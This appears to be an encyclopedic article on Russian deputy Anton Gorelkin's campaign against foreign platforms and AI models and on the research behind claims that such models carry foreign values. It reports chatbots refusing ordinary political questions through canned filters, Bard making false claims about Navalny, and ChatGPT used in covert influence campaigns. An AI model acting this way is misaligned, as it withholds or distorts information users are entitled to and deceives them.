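# Anton Gorelkin on ChatGPT, foreign AI platforms and Russian AI sovereignty

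## Gorelkin's office and record on foreign platforms

Anton Gorelkin (born 1982) is a deputy in the State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, and a member of the governing party, United Russia. He worked as a journalist and then in the regional administration in Kemerovo, in south-western Siberia, before entering the Duma in 2016. He is now first deputy chair of its committee on information policy, information technology and communications, and is one of the Russian legislators who speak most often about foreign technology platforms.

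Gorelkin's work on foreign platforms now includes artificial intelligence (AI). He opposes reliance on foreign AI services and favours Russian ones. The services discussed here run on large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. The American company OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and the Chinese company DeepSeek makes a chatbot and models of the same name. Yandex, Russia's largest search and internet company, makes YandexGPT, and Sber, the country's largest bank, which the state controls, makes GigaChat.

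The dispute is about the values a model reflects (Gorelkin speaks of a Russian "cultural code"), whether Russians can count on access to it, where their data goes, and whether Russian developers can supply a substitute. Much of this predates the chatbots. Gorelkin was already arguing about who should own and control Russia's online services in 2019. His record since then is a fair guide to what he wants and how much of it he can get.

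### The post and its powers

Gorelkin kept his seat and his committee post after the September 2026 parliamentary election. He won the Kemerovo single-member district, No. 102, with 69.16% of the vote, according to the local news site VSE42.RU's *Кто прошёл в Госдуму от Кузбасса на выборах* (2026). On 13 October the new Duma reappointed him first deputy chair of the information policy committee, as the business daily Ведомости reported in *Горелкин переназначен первым зампредом комитета Госдумы по информполитике* (2026). A committee can have several first deputy chairs. The State Duma's notice of that day's vote, *Избраны первые заместители и заместители председателей комитетов и комиссий Государственной Думы*, lists four for the labour committee.

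The committee's remit has probably shrunk. In September Dmitry Medvedev, the head of United Russia, announced a separate committee on digital development and artificial intelligence. The party nominated Alexander Sidyakin, a co-author of the 2012 bill on "foreign agents", to chair it, according to Meduza's *В Госдуме появится комитет по ИИ* (2026). The new committee was operating by 17 November, when the Duma added a member to it, according to Парламентская газета's *Депутат Ткачев вошел в состав Комитета Госдумы по цифровому развитию* (2026). Gorelkin, who talks about foreign chatbots more than any other deputy, does not chair the new committee.

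Like any deputy, Gorelkin can introduce bills. A senior committee post also gives him influence over other people's bills, because the responsible committee screens amendments before the second reading, when a bill can change most. In July 2019 Gorelkin described the second reading as the occasion to rewrite a bill "completely", Interfax reported in *Sponsor of draft bill on significant IT companies ready to redraft it*. After three readings, a bill still needs the upper house's approval, the president's signature and official publication.

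Gorelkin cannot order anyone to block a website. That power lies with the executive, chiefly with Roskomnadzor, the state agency that supervises communications. When Gorelkin announces that a foreign service is finished in Russia, his statement is a forecast or a signal from someone close to the people who decide.

He makes most of these announcements on his channels on Telegram and MAX, a Russian messenger, and news agencies and newspapers quote them from there. Not all of them favour restriction. On 7 October 2026 he wrote on Telegram that the Duma was not considering a ban on social media for children, a measure he called excessive, and that parents should supervise them, according to Коммерсантъ's *Горелкин исключил введение в России запрета на соцсети для детей* (2026). The same day he told a forum that anonymity was one of the internet's fundamental problems, according to Парламентская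 газета's *Депутат Горелкин* (2026).

### The 2019 bill on foreign ownership

Platform sovereignty is the aim of having the online services a country depends on owned, hosted and regulated domestically. Gorelkin's bill of 26 July 2019 dealt mainly with ownership and targeted Russian companies.

The law firm Debevoise described the mechanism in *Significant Informational Resources* (2019). A government commission could, on Roskomnadzor's proposal, designate a website, information system or program as a "significant informational resource" if its owner could use it to collect information about users in Russia. Roskomnadzor was to consider the number of users, the amount of information and the expected effect on the country's data infrastructure, which left the commission wide discretion. Only Russian citizens and Russian companies could own such a resource. Foreign investors, including Russian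 firms with more than 20% foreign participation, could together hold at most 20% of the owning company unless the commission allowed more.

The cap applied to voting rights. If foreigners held 60% of a designated company and Russians 40%, the foreigners could vote shares worth only 20% of the company. Their other shares would carry no vote and would not count towards a quorum. Russian holders would then have 40 of the remaining 60 votes, a two-thirds majority, without buying any more shares. A company that still failed to comply after six months would lose the right to advertise the service or to use it for targeted advertising in Russia. The bill also required hardware and personal data to stay in the country, and allowed foreigners to see information about Russian users only with the commission's consent.

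Yandex was the obvious case because its parent company was Dutch and most of its shares traded on Nasdaq. Yandex warned that the bill "could destroy the unique ecosystem of Internet businesses" in Russia, and its shares fell by more than 3% on the first trading day after the bill's submission, according to Reuters' *Yandex Shares Drop on Draft Foreign Ownership Law* (2019). Mail.ru, the other large Russian internet group, also objected, as did the communications minister, Konstantin Noskov, who called the two companies "our national treasure" and feared for their ability to compete abroad. Deputy Prime Minister Maxim Akimov called the bill "destructive", as Reuters reported in *Russia to Rework Draft Law on Limiting Foreign Ownership* (2019).

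Noskov accepted Gorelkin's goal of sovereignty but objected to how Gorelkin pursued it. Russia was unusual in having its own search engine that could compete with Google, and foreign capital had helped pay for it. If a rule drove that capital out, it might weaken Yandex and make Russia more dependent on Google.

Gorelkin conceded at once that the bill's text could change, calling it "an invitation to discussion" on 30 July, but he defended its principle. He told Reuters in an interview for *Russian Lawmaker Says Draft Foreign Ownership Law Not Aimed at Nationalizing Yandex* (2019) that Yandex "should not be state-owned, but it should be Russian", and that it should move its registration from the Netherlands to Russia. He asked what would guarantee that a foreign investor would not decide tomorrow to close or restructure Yandex's taxi or payment service. Google and Facebook had nothing to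 fear, he said, because the bill covered only companies for which Russia was the core market, perhaps three to five of them. In 2019 he saw the danger in foreign shareholders of Russian services and left foreign services out of scope, a narrower idea of dependence than the one he later applied to WhatsApp.

Investors reacted most strongly in October, after reports that the Kremlin favoured the bill. Yandex shares fell 17% in the first minutes of trading in New York on 11 October, and the company lost more than $1 billion in value, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Shares Plummet as Russia Considers Limits on Foreign Ownership* (2019). One analyst thought a possible leak of customer data from the company's payment arm had contributed, so Gorelkin's bill may not explain the whole fall.

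A week later, state bodies still disagreed about the bill. The antimonopoly service and Roskomnadzor backed the concept, the Communications Ministry declined to back it, and the government as a whole would accept the bill only if foreigners could hold up to 50% of the votes minus one share, a parliamentary source told Interfax (*Govt recommends restricting foreign participation in significant Internet resources*). By early November, the draft's cap on foreign ownership had risen from 20% to 49%, according to bne IntelliNews' *Draft law limiting foreign ownership of Russian tech companies softened* (2019).

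Yandex then settled, proposing on 18 November that a "Public Interest Foundation" hold its golden share, as Cordell reported in *Yandex Proposes Sweeping Restructure to Allay Government Concerns* (2019). Sberbank had held this special share, which carried veto powers, until then. The foundation would be able to stop any single holder from building a stake above 10%, name two of Yandex's eleven directors, and veto deals that transferred intellectual property or Russian users' data. Yandex executives would fill three of the eleven seats on the foundation's own board, and state-affiliated universities and business associations would fill the rest. The arrangement also addressed a worry about voting control after the death of the founder, Arkady Volozh. Russians held most of the voting rights, but largely through him, and an automatic conversion of shares on his death would have shifted the balance.

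Gorelkin announced the bill's withdrawal the same day on Facebook, which Russia banned in 2022. "I said a thousand times that my bill is not about Yandex," he wrote. He said its purpose was to "protect our digital sovereignty" and that he was confident a revised version would pass.

The bill failed as legislation but was fairly effective as pressure. Less than four months after its submission, its main target had offered to create a body with vetoes over large stakes and user data, both of which the bill had sought to control. The company had also kept its foreign investors. It is hard to tell how much of this to credit to Gorelkin, since Volozh said that talks on a new structure had run for more than a year, and the presidential administration had endorsed the idea of a cap. Prokopenko (2019), in *What's Behind Russia's New Offensive Against the Internet Economy?*, traced that year's measures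 against internet companies to an alliance of officials and security agents, the ambitions of state-connected business and the authorities' wish to control the internet. On that reading, Gorelkin's bill was one of several instruments, and the talk of "sovereignty" was partly about who would get the assets.

### Local offices and a national messenger

In May 2021 Alexander Khinshtein, who then chaired the information policy committee, announced a bill to make large foreign internet companies open Russian offices. Gorelkin, then an ordinary member of the committee, backed it, writing on Telegram that "With the appearance of necessary legislation cooperation should get better". *Russia Moves to Force Tech Giants to Set Up Local Offices* (The Moscow Times, 2021) quotes the comment and notes that in January Russian authorities had accused foreign social media of leaving up calls to protest in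 support of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny. In that context, "cooperation" probably meant removing such posts.

President Putin signed the law, No. 236-FZ, on 1 July 2021. It covers internet companies with at least 500,000 daily users in Russia that also offer material in Russian or another language of the country, aim advertising at Russian customers, process their personal data or take their money. Richter explained in *Foreign IT giants receive special law* (2021) that such a company must open a branch, representative office or subsidiary and keep an account with Roskomnadzor. Penalties escalate from bans on advertising and on appearing in search results to limits on payments and data transfers, and finally to a full block. The duty to have a physical presence began on 1 January 2022, according to Clifford Chance's *Landing Law* (2021). Interfax reported in *Bill introducing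 turnover-based fines over failure to comply with grounding law* that the committee proposed fines based on turnover that March for companies that ignored this duty. The law's tests are not limited to social media, so a foreign chatbot with enough Russian users would also meet them.

If the web agency Ateo Digital's *Hey, pay up* is accurate, the Duma has passed Gorelkin's bill fining Russian websites up to 700,000 roubles for letting users log in through Google, Apple or other foreign accounts.

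By 2025 Gorelkin was talking about replacing foreign platforms with Russian ones. On 18 July he wrote on Telegram that it was time for WhatsApp, owned by the American company Meta, to prepare to leave the Russian market. He thought it "very likely" that WhatsApp would be added to a list of software from "unfriendly" countries that the government was compiling on Putin's orders, and said MAX, from the Russian company VK, was its obvious successor. He predicted that Telegram would probably escape the list, especially if it complied with Russian rules, according to Meduza's *Russian lawmaker says WhatsApp should 'prepare to leave' the country* (2025). VK, formerly Mail.ru Group, had resisted Gorelkin's ownership bill but now stood to gain from his campaign.

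About 68% of Russians used WhatsApp daily, and Putin had signed a law authorising a state-backed messenger only the month before, according to Reuters' *Russian lawmakers say 'security threat' WhatsApp should prepare to leave Russia* (2025). The national-security argument came from another deputy, Anton Nemkin, according to Verdict. The Kremlin's reply shows the limits of Gorelkin's authority as first deputy chair. Asked about his statement, the presidential spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said only that WhatsApp must obey Russian law if it wanted to stay, according to TASS's *WhatsApp must comply with Russian laws*.

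Russia did go on to restrict WhatsApp, so the signal was accurate. Replacing it with MAX has gone less smoothly. In October 2026 WhatsApp's Russian audience was a third smaller than before the blocking began, but it had been growing again since July, and Telegram's had risen by 26% in a year, according to BFM.ru's *Российская аудитория WhatsApp начала расти в этом году впервые после начала блокировки* (2026). MAX had a Russian owner and Russian regulators, but it still depended on an American company, Apple, to distribute it through the App Store, and Russian law could not change that. Apple removed it from the store in June 2026, which limited access for more than 20 million people with Apple devices, as Москаль reported in *«У него всё будет хорошо»* (2026).

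### Caution about AI in general

Gorelkin's wariness of AI extends beyond foreign services. On 20 August 2026, commenting on his MAX channel on research by the analytics company Similarweb into young Americans' use of chatbots, he denied that there was an anti-AI movement among them but said that part of the internet audience was tired of the glut of AI tools and wanted to search in the old ways. He expected AI tools and traditional search to coexist, according to Парламентская газета's *Депутат Горелкин* (2026). In October he proposed a right to request human review of any decision made with AI, above all in dismissals, loan applications and welfare benefits. Organisations would have to warn people beforehand that an algorithm was assessing them, and would have 30 days to answer a request. The reviewer would have to write a short justification of their own rather than simply agree with the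 program's conclusion, according to RT's *Депутат Горелкин предложил защитить россиян от решений, принятых ИИ* (2026). As he described it, the safeguard would apply to Russian models as much as to ChatGPT, and would put duties on the domestic companies and agencies that his campaign against foreign services tends to favour.

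## The claim that foreign models carry foreign values

On 2 September 2026, at the Eastern Economic Forum, a yearly business conference in Vladivostok, Gorelkin said that a national model must match the Russian "cultural code". This included "even meme culture", according to Парламентская газета. He also told Вести, the state broadcaster's news site, that large models from all over the world now compete at the level of cultural code, "whether they want to or not". He said Russia wants its own models to be accessible and effective at that level and to understand the country's outlook, memes and jokes (*Горелкин рассказал о соперничестве ИИ-моделей на уровне культурного кода*, 2026). He linked the AI law that Putin signed in late July to an intensifying global race.

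None of this mentions ChatGPT. News searches turn up no statement by Gorelkin from 2023 on that ChatGPT is biased or carries Western values, and none about the values in Chinese models. His complaint about foreign models is mostly implied by what he asks of Russian ones.

Putin complained to an AI conference in Moscow on 24 November 2023 that some Western search engines and generative models work in "a very selective, biased way" and sometimes "simply ignore and cancel" Russian culture. He said that many of them are trained on Western data for a Western market, and that their monopoly in Russia would be "unacceptable, dangerous and inadmissible", according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Says Russia Must Rival 'Dangerous' Western AI*. The Moscow Times (2024) also quotes Putin objecting to the "Western ethics" in such models, and the prime minister saying they have "a different understanding of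 good and evil".

Gorelkin repeats Putin's core argument that a model carries the culture of its makers and that Russia therefore needs its own. His tone is milder than Putin's. He speaks of competition, whereas Putin spoke of monopoly, and he does not accuse anyone of cancelling Russia. He also mentions memes and humour, which do not appear in Putin's reported remarks.

Russian leaders saw values as a security matter well before chatbots. Small Wars Journal (2026) traces this to December 2011, when tens of thousands of young people who had organised through social media gathered on Moscow's Bolotnaya Square after fraud in the Duma elections. On this account, Putin concluded that Western values had become a means of destabilising the state.

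The argument against foreign models depends on four premises: that training text and later tuning give a model values, that the values of foreign models conflict with Russian ones, that users absorb those values, and that a domestic model would not have the same fault. Gorelkin has never laid the argument out this way and may not accept every premise, but unless all four are true, there is little reason, on grounds of values, to prefer GigaChat to ChatGPT.

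### How training produces a slant

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word, or part of a word, across an enormous body of text. If most of that text describes an event in one way, the model will most likely describe it that way too, even if nobody intended this. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that Western models avoided topics banned in China when users wrote in simplified Chinese characters, the script of the mainland, but not when they wrote in traditional ones. This is probably because the mainland's censors had already shaped the text the models were trained on.

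The developer then tunes the model using people's ratings of sample answers. It adjusts the model towards the kind of answer the raters prefer, so their judgement, and that of whoever wrote their instructions, influences the model. Many companies also add a separate filter that checks the question or the answer and can substitute a fixed message.

The premise that training gives a model values is therefore sound, if "values" means a steady tendency to answer one way. Профиль reported in *Российские ученые изучили культурный код ИИ* (2026) on a Russian study which found that models take on the values of the people who train them, mostly during tuning. It also found that GigaChat and YandexGPT, which are tuned inside Russia, reproduce the Russian context more accurately. This is probably the best support for Gorelkin's wish for models that recognize the references. But the same study found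 that the language of a question affects the answer more than the choice of model does, so a Russian who writes to ChatGPT in Russian would already get part of what a domestic model is meant to provide.

### Do foreign models conflict with Russian values?

Researchers have examined this claim most closely on the subject of the war in Ukraine. Baysha and Trofimov (2026), in *On the Ideological Biases of Generative AI*, asked the free version of GPT-5 to act as a political consultant and explain the origins of the conflict, including the roles of Russia and the West in the Maidan protests of 2013–14 and the fighting in Donbas. They analysed its 958-word answer phrase by phrase. In the answer, Russia "sought to keep Ukraine in its strategic orbit", while the West supported the protesters "politically" and dealt with the opposition "diplomatically". The answer presented the protests as a call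 for the rule of law and a break with oligarchs, and did not mention the radical nationalists who took part. Baysha and Trofimov concluded that ChatGPT had produced a black-and-white story that repeated the West's image of Russia.

Their contrast in wording is real, but the study is too small to support that conclusion. It rests on one answer to one prompt, in English, with no other model for comparison. Baysha and Trofimov also judge bias by one side's account, treating the change of government in 2014 as a coup and counting departures from that account as bias. The answer did include points awkward for Kyiv and its allies: that Yanukovych's removal had not followed every constitutional procedure, that Ukraine was reluctant to grant Donbas special status, and that Russia saw Ukraine's growing military cooperation with NATO as an existential threat.

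A much larger test supports the direction of their finding. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, gave three American models (GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) twenty statements about the war in 112 languages, ten times each, and collected 67,200 agreement scores. Half the statements took a Russian line and half a Ukrainian one. A model's balance is its average agreement with the Russian statements minus its average agreement with the Ukrainian ones. It ranges from -100 to 100, and a negative balance means the model agreed more with the Ukrainian statements.

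The result in Russian was almost exactly the same, at -44.97. The balance was -70.49 in Ukrainian, -53.87 in Swedish and -42.72 in Mandarin, and it favoured Ukraine in every language. So an American model's answers lean against the Kremlin's position on the war even when the user writes in Russian, though less than in Ukrainian.

This does not necessarily show bias, because Chupilkin labels statements by which side they favour, not by whether they are true. One of the Ukrainian statements is that the country's internationally recognised borders give it a legitimate claim to Crimea, and a model may agree because the law and the evidence support it. It is much easier to show that a model's answers conflict with official Russian policy than that they are distorted.

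The differences in answers between languages also matter for Gorelkin's remedy. Answers were relatively more favourable to Russia in the languages of countries where the public thinks better of Russia (correlation 0.57 across 35 countries). Chupilkin suggests that each side's wartime messages spread through many languages and end up in training text, but did not trace any particular message. If so, a state can shift foreign models' answers somewhat by changing what people publish, without owning the models.

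The traditional "spiritual and moral values" named in Russian state policy cover far more than the war. Seredkina, Seletkova and Mikhailovsky (2026) compared models on this wider range of values in *Large Language Models as Political Actors*, a paper in a St Petersburg Polytechnic journal. They gave ChatGPT, DeepSeek, GigaChat and Yandex's Alice AI the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online test of political attitudes. Each model had to answer from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree), and the researchers repeated the survey two or three days later.

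The Russian models' answers were more conservative about the family and diversity policies, as Gorelkin would hope, but the widest differences were about economics. All four models' answers matched completely on nine statements. They rejected racial superiority, backed progressive taxation and favoured rehabilitating offenders over punishing them. The Russian models' answers were also liberal about sexuality, like ChatGPT's, although Russian state policy on the subject is firmly conservative.

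Seredkina and colleagues attribute the overlap to a shared Western framework. They argue that a Russian model can be national in its politics while taking its basic categories, such as rights, efficiency and the market, from Western scholarship. To check this, they had ChatGPT answer five of the statements from English sources, then Russian, then Chinese. The scores from English and Russian sources were identical on all five statements, and the score from Chinese sources differed each time.

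Five statements are weak evidence for a theory of civilisations, and forced numerical answers are a poor guide to what a model writes when it can explain its answers. Between the two rounds, ChatGPT changed 12 answers and DeepSeek changed 15, compared with two for the Russian models, so some of the differences between foreign and Russian models may be noise. The overlap on sexuality is harder to dismiss, because the developers of the Russian models presumably would not want it.

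Foreign chatbots have also erred in the Kremlin's favour. In *The silence of the LLMs*, Urman and Makhortykh (2025) asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard (now Gemini) political questions in Russian, Ukrainian and English. Bard consistently refused to discuss Putin in Russian, even when Google's search engine had the information. Its refusals broadly matched censorship guidelines that the Russian authorities had issued, according to leaks connected with Yandex. It was also more prone than the other chatbots to make false claims about opponents of the Russian government, such as Navalny. The companies have since replaced these models, so the results are weak evidence about today's services, but they do show that American ownership does not guarantee "Western" answers for Russian users.

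There is less evidence on Chinese models, and it is mixed. Seredkina and colleagues place DeepSeek between ChatGPT and the Russian models, as a technocratic system that leans towards the state. They also cite Haslett and colleagues (2025), who found that Chinese models reproduce many liberal-democratic values associated with the United States. Noels and colleagues found that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refuse more questions about Chinese politicians than about others. This is a foreign political influence, but mostly on the subject of China. An objection to DeepSeek based on foreign values would need its own argument, which Gorelkin has apparently not made.

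### Do users absorb the slant?

In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, which Chupilkin cites, 10% of respondents had used a chatbot for news in the previous week. This figure measures only exposure, and Chupilkin leaves open whether the lean in the answers changes anyone's beliefs about the war.

Chupilkin cites two sets of experiments relevant to whether exposure to a model can change people's beliefs. Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 can persuade people in structured online debates. Glickman and Sharot (2025) found that interacting with biased AI systems can amplify people's perceptual, emotional and social biases.

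For the premise to hold, ChatGPT would have to influence people less directly than in a debate, through slant they encounter while asking for recipes or help with homework. The research on biased systems is closer to this and makes the premise more plausible, but perceptual and social biases differ from views on religion, the family or the nation. Users with no opinion yet may also be easier to sway than those with an opinion to defend. At present, the claim that Russians absorb foreign values from everyday chatbot use has less evidence than any other part of the argument.

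The debate experiments point to a different danger, that a foreign company or government could deliberately use a popular chatbot to influence its users' views. A domestic owner would remove that foreign risk but would be able to do the same thing.

### Would a Russian model be different?

If training gives every model a slant, a Russian model will have one too. Boldina (2025), in *Проблема предвзятости текстовых генеративных нейросетей в контексте журналистской деятельности*, analysed answers from ChatGPT, DeepSeek and YandexGPT and found that each had an ideological bias connected with its country of origin. Gorelkin may not see this as a problem, since he asks for a model that fits Russian values rather than a neutral one. The practical question is whether national tuning reliably produces such a model.

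Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, found that it may not. They compared four open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that others can run them and train them further. These were Google's Gemma 3 and three versions of it adapted by different teams: Saiga for Russian, and Lapa and MamayLM for Ukrainian. They asked each model in Russian, Ukrainian and English about ten disputed wartime subjects, including Crimea, "denazification" and the killings at Bucha. For each subject, the model had to divide 100% of probability between two opposing positions, one of them the Russian state's.

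The Russian-oriented model rejected the Russian state's narratives most strongly, while the Ukrainian-oriented one resisted them least when the questions were in Russian. Kamińska and Klynina attribute this to the make-up of the training text, the languages it covered and the format of the question, which mattered more than a model's nominal nationality. Saiga is very different from YandexGPT and GigaChat, which large companies back, so the result does not show that those two would behave the same way. But it weakens the assumption that a model tuned for Russians will give the answers the Russian state would like, particularly where the developer starts from a foreign base model.

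Gorelkin's "cultural code" also combines understanding a culture with sharing its outlook, which a test would have to measure separately. A foreign company can improve its model's understanding of Russian jokes with more Russian text. But a model can explain an outlook well and still give answers that contradict it. The evidence for a domestic advantage is better for understanding, where GigaChat and YandexGPT did better in the study in Профиль, than for sharing an outlook.

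### Traditional values and "intellectual honesty"

At the forum, Gorelkin demanded that Russia use a single transparent procedure to test whether its models conform to traditional values. He also demanded that one of the main criteria be "intellectual honesty", meaning that the models should give honest, unambiguous answers on any topic, without memorised phrases or primitive restrictions.

The two demands are often compatible. A model asked about marriage can present a conservative view sympathetically and still report accurately what research has found about divorce. The demands conflict when the official position is a factual claim that the evidence contradicts.

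One such case is Bucha, a town near Kyiv that Russian troops held in early 2022 and where civilians were massacred. The Russian government denies responsibility, and Kamińska and Klynina count that denial among the disinformation narratives in their test. In May 2024 Valery Fadeyev, the head of the presidential Human Rights Council, complained that Yandex's assistant Alisa and VK's Marusia would not answer questions about Bucha or about the legal status of Donetsk and Luhansk. ChatGPT did answer, and Fadeyev said its response was not the "harsh [Western] propaganda" he had expected, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024). Gorelkin's line about memorised phrases describes the same behaviour that Fadeyev complained about.

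Suppose a Russian user asks a national model who killed the civilians in Bucha. If it follows the evidence, it contradicts the government, and its developer will probably get into trouble. If it repeats the government's denial, its answer is dishonest. Refusing to answer is the kind of restriction Gorelkin rejects. The model could present both accounts and let the user choose, but Gorelkin asked for unambiguous answers, and giving the denial the same weight as the evidence is not very honest either.

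Russian developers have tended to make their models refuse to answer. Noels and colleagues gave 14 models a very mild request, "Tell me about" followed by the name of a political figure. They used 2,371 names and whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. Only 3.3% of the 156,486 responses they kept were refusals, but GigaChat and YandexGPT refused at very high rates in Russian, their main language. Both refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. If they refused only because they lacked knowledge, they should have done best on these questions.

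GigaChat and YandexGPT both gave "canned" refusals, which the researchers defined as the same text returned in reply to several different questions. This repetition suggests that the text came from a filter around the model rather than from the model itself. Of the other twelve models, only Baidu's gave canned refusals, and it did so rarely. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, the former American president's son, YandexGPT replied that many websites had information on the topic and offered a link to Yandex's search page.

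These were late-2024 versions, and the developers may have loosened the filters since. Gemini, with its default safety settings, also refused often, most of all when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. The two Russian models differed in that their refusals were concentrated in Russian and on Russian politicians, where a domestic model ought to be most useful to Russians.

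Removing the canned replies would meet part of Gorelkin's demand, but a model can also mislead by leaving things out, which a count of refusals would miss. Noels and colleagues checked whether descriptions omitted a crime, or a contribution to human rights, that at least 80% of the models mentioned. YandexGPT and Anthropic's Claude both had relatively high omission rates, perhaps partly because they write shorter answers than most models. A consensus among mainly Western models is also an imperfect standard for judging a Russian one.

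Under Gorelkin's transparent procedure, somebody would have to decide what counts as a correct answer about Bucha and publish the decision. An examiner who accepted the documented account would be certifying something the government denies, while requiring the denial would mean publicly penalising truthful answers. It would be easiest to leave such questions off the test, but Yandex and Sber would then have good reason to keep their filters.

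## Access restrictions and data security

The owner of a foreign AI model could cut off Russian users or keep a copy of everything they typed, even if the Russian government approved of the model's answers. Gorelkin raised both risks about other online services in July 2019. He worried that a foreign investor might close Yandex's services, and he proposed that users' personal data stay in Russia.

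A brief news search found no dated statement by Gorelkin on the risk of access restrictions or the data security risk in ChatGPT, DeepSeek or any other chatbot, though he may have made one on his Telegram or MAX channels. Applying his arguments about other platforms to chatbots is therefore an extrapolation.

It is also unclear whether he is more lenient towards Chinese services than American ones. His 2019 bill capped foreign ownership regardless of the investor's country, a standard that would treat DeepSeek and ChatGPT alike. In 2025, however, he expected WhatsApp to join a list of software from "unfriendly" countries, a label the Russian government applies to the United States and its allies but not to China. Such a list would exclude DeepSeek, even though a Chinese company can also withdraw its service or read what its users type.

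### OpenAI's refusal of Russian users

Geographic blocking is a company's refusal to serve users who connect from certain countries. The company checks the internet address of each connection, which usually reveals the country. Antipov (2026) reports in *В России появились новые проблемы с доступом к ChatGPT* that Russia is not on OpenAI's list of supported countries, and that OpenAI warns that people who use ChatGPT from unsupported countries may lose their accounts.

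Many Russians get around the restrictions, often with a VPN, which routes their traffic through another country. Others buy access from resellers, who offer places in team subscriptions, ready-made accounts and keys that let a program use the model. *The Game is Over* (www1.ru, 2026), relying on the Telegram channel Baza, reported that by May 2026 resellers' prices had risen several times over and mass resale had almost stopped because OpenAI was detecting suspicious devices and locations more often.

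www1.ru (2025) reported that in December 2025 the Russian mobile operator Beeline began offering ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek to customers of every Russian operator, with no workaround needed. The free package covered 100 questions to DeepSeek or 300 to GPT-5-nano, one of OpenAI's smaller models.

These routes work only until the American companies close them. Ivan Kopylov, an engineer at the Russian developer MWS AI, said in October 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, did not always enforce their bans on Russia and China carefully. He thought they might block Russians completely once their shares were listed, according to Верпета (2026) in *В MWS AI допустили полную блокировку россиян в ChatGPT и Claude*. Kopylov's employer would gain customers from such a block, but he was probably right that restrictions would tighten. Reports appeared a week later that Claude was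 blocking Russians' accounts after checking their passports, according to Казаков (2026) in *В МВД заявили о риске утечки личных данных при использовании ChatGPT*.

This is the best evidence for the access argument. A Russian company that builds its customer service on ChatGPT could lose access overnight, with little hope of getting it back. That risk is a reason to keep a substitute ready, but it does not mean Russians should stop using ChatGPT while it works, and a Russian ban would guarantee the loss of access that the argument warns about.

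### Access to Chinese models

DeepSeek works in Russia without a VPN, according to Громова's guide *DeepSeek («Дипсик»)* (2026), so for now it is the more dependable foreign service, but that could change. In July 2026 the Chinese government was discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to partly or entirely close their most powerful models, both open-source and closed, to foreigners, according to Российская газета's *Ограничение доступа к зарубежным нейросетям ускорит развитие отечественных моделей* (2026), which cited Reuters. The stated aim was to keep the technology in China, so good relations between Moscow and Beijing would not necessarily exempt Russians.

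A foreign service can also get worse for reasons unrelated to politics. In November DeepSeek was short of computing power, stopped supporting conversations idle for more than seven days and cut the amount of text a user could enter at once, according to CNews' *DeepSeek не хватает мощностей* (2026). Russian developers can run short of computing power too, so this risk is a weak reason to prefer them.

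### Bans on particular accounts

In August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of accounts that it linked to a covert Russian campaign. The accounts promoted an invented "International Burke Institute", supposedly a community of experts based in Israel. Its publications criticised the United States, France and Germany. According to CNews' *ChatGPT блокирует российские аккаунты* (2026), OpenAI said the operators worked from Russia and used software to get around its access restrictions. The Russian authorities reject such accusations.

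In 2024, OpenAI reported stopping two operations, Doppelganger and Bad Grammar, which had used ChatGPT to write posts and comments about Ukraine, the United States, Moldova and the Baltic states. According to The Moscow Times' *В России могли начать блокировку ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI banned accounts belonging to Rybar, a project connected with the Russian military, in February 2026.

These bans add little to the case that ordinary Russians cannot rely on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it banned the users for their conduct, so a student who wants help with an essay does not face the same risk as someone running a fake institute. Geographic blocking had also failed to keep the operators out. The August ban is more relevant to data security, because OpenAI must have examined at least some of what the operators typed in order to describe how they used ChatGPT.

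### The interruption of September 2026

On 6 September 2026, Russians began to complain that ChatGPT's website and app would not open. The Moscow Times reported complaints from 27 regions, including Moscow, St Petersburg, Samara, Udmurtia and Tatarstan. The technology site Comss tested chatgpt.com from five points in Russia. Each time, the connection broke while the device and server were setting up encryption, before any request reached OpenAI. The company's openai.com address still worked.

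The connection seems to have been cut before it reached OpenAI, whereas with geographic blocking the company receives the connection and refuses it. Browsers often send a site's name unencrypted at the start of a connection, so equipment in a Russian network can recognise the name and cut the connection. This would explain why one OpenAI address failed and another did not.

Antipov described this mechanism but warned that no reproducible measurements had confirmed it. OpenAI logged no worldwide outage on 6 or 7 September. Roskomnadzor had not announced a block when Antipov wrote on 7 September, and access returned after several hours, according to BFM.ru's *Сайт нейросети ChatGPT перестал открываться в России* (2026). The cause could have been a test of blocking equipment, a mistake or an ordinary network fault.

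No lasting block seems to have followed. On 8 November the Interior Ministry was advising Russians to check ChatGPT's memory settings, which suggests they could still reach the site. OpenAI still refuses to offer its services in Russia.

If someone in Russia cut the connection, the episode is not evidence that foreign suppliers are unreliable. It would be circular for the authorities to block ChatGPT and then cite its absence as a reason to use GigaChat. Russians' access also depends on their own government, which has sent mixed signals. In March 2026 the digital ministry published proposals under which foreign AI tools that broke new rules could be banned or restricted, Osborn reported for Reuters. In June Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said the government was not considering any bans on foreign models, according to Ferra.ru's *Вице-премьер Григоренко* (2026).

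### What happens to a prompt

When an accountant in Kazan pastes a client's figures into a foreign chatbot, the text leaves the computer encrypted, so the Russian internet provider can usually see which site it is going to but not what it says. The chatbot company then decrypts the text on a server, usually abroad, so that the model can process it, and from then on the client's privacy depends on the company.

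The company normally saves the conversation so that the user can return to it, and may also use the text to train later models. In Российская газета's *Переписки с DeepSeek оказались в открытом доступе* (2026), Yuri Silaev, who heads a laboratory for trusted AI at the Moscow university RTU MIREA, advised users to find out whether a service does this, how long it keeps data, whether they can delete it, where the company processes it and who else may receive it.

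Geographic blocking can make Russians' data less safe by pushing them towards sellers they have no reason to trust. Using an intermediary can give another party access to what users write. A question sent through Beeline's service passes through a Russian company before it reaches the model's owner, and a reseller who keeps the password to an account can open its saved conversations.

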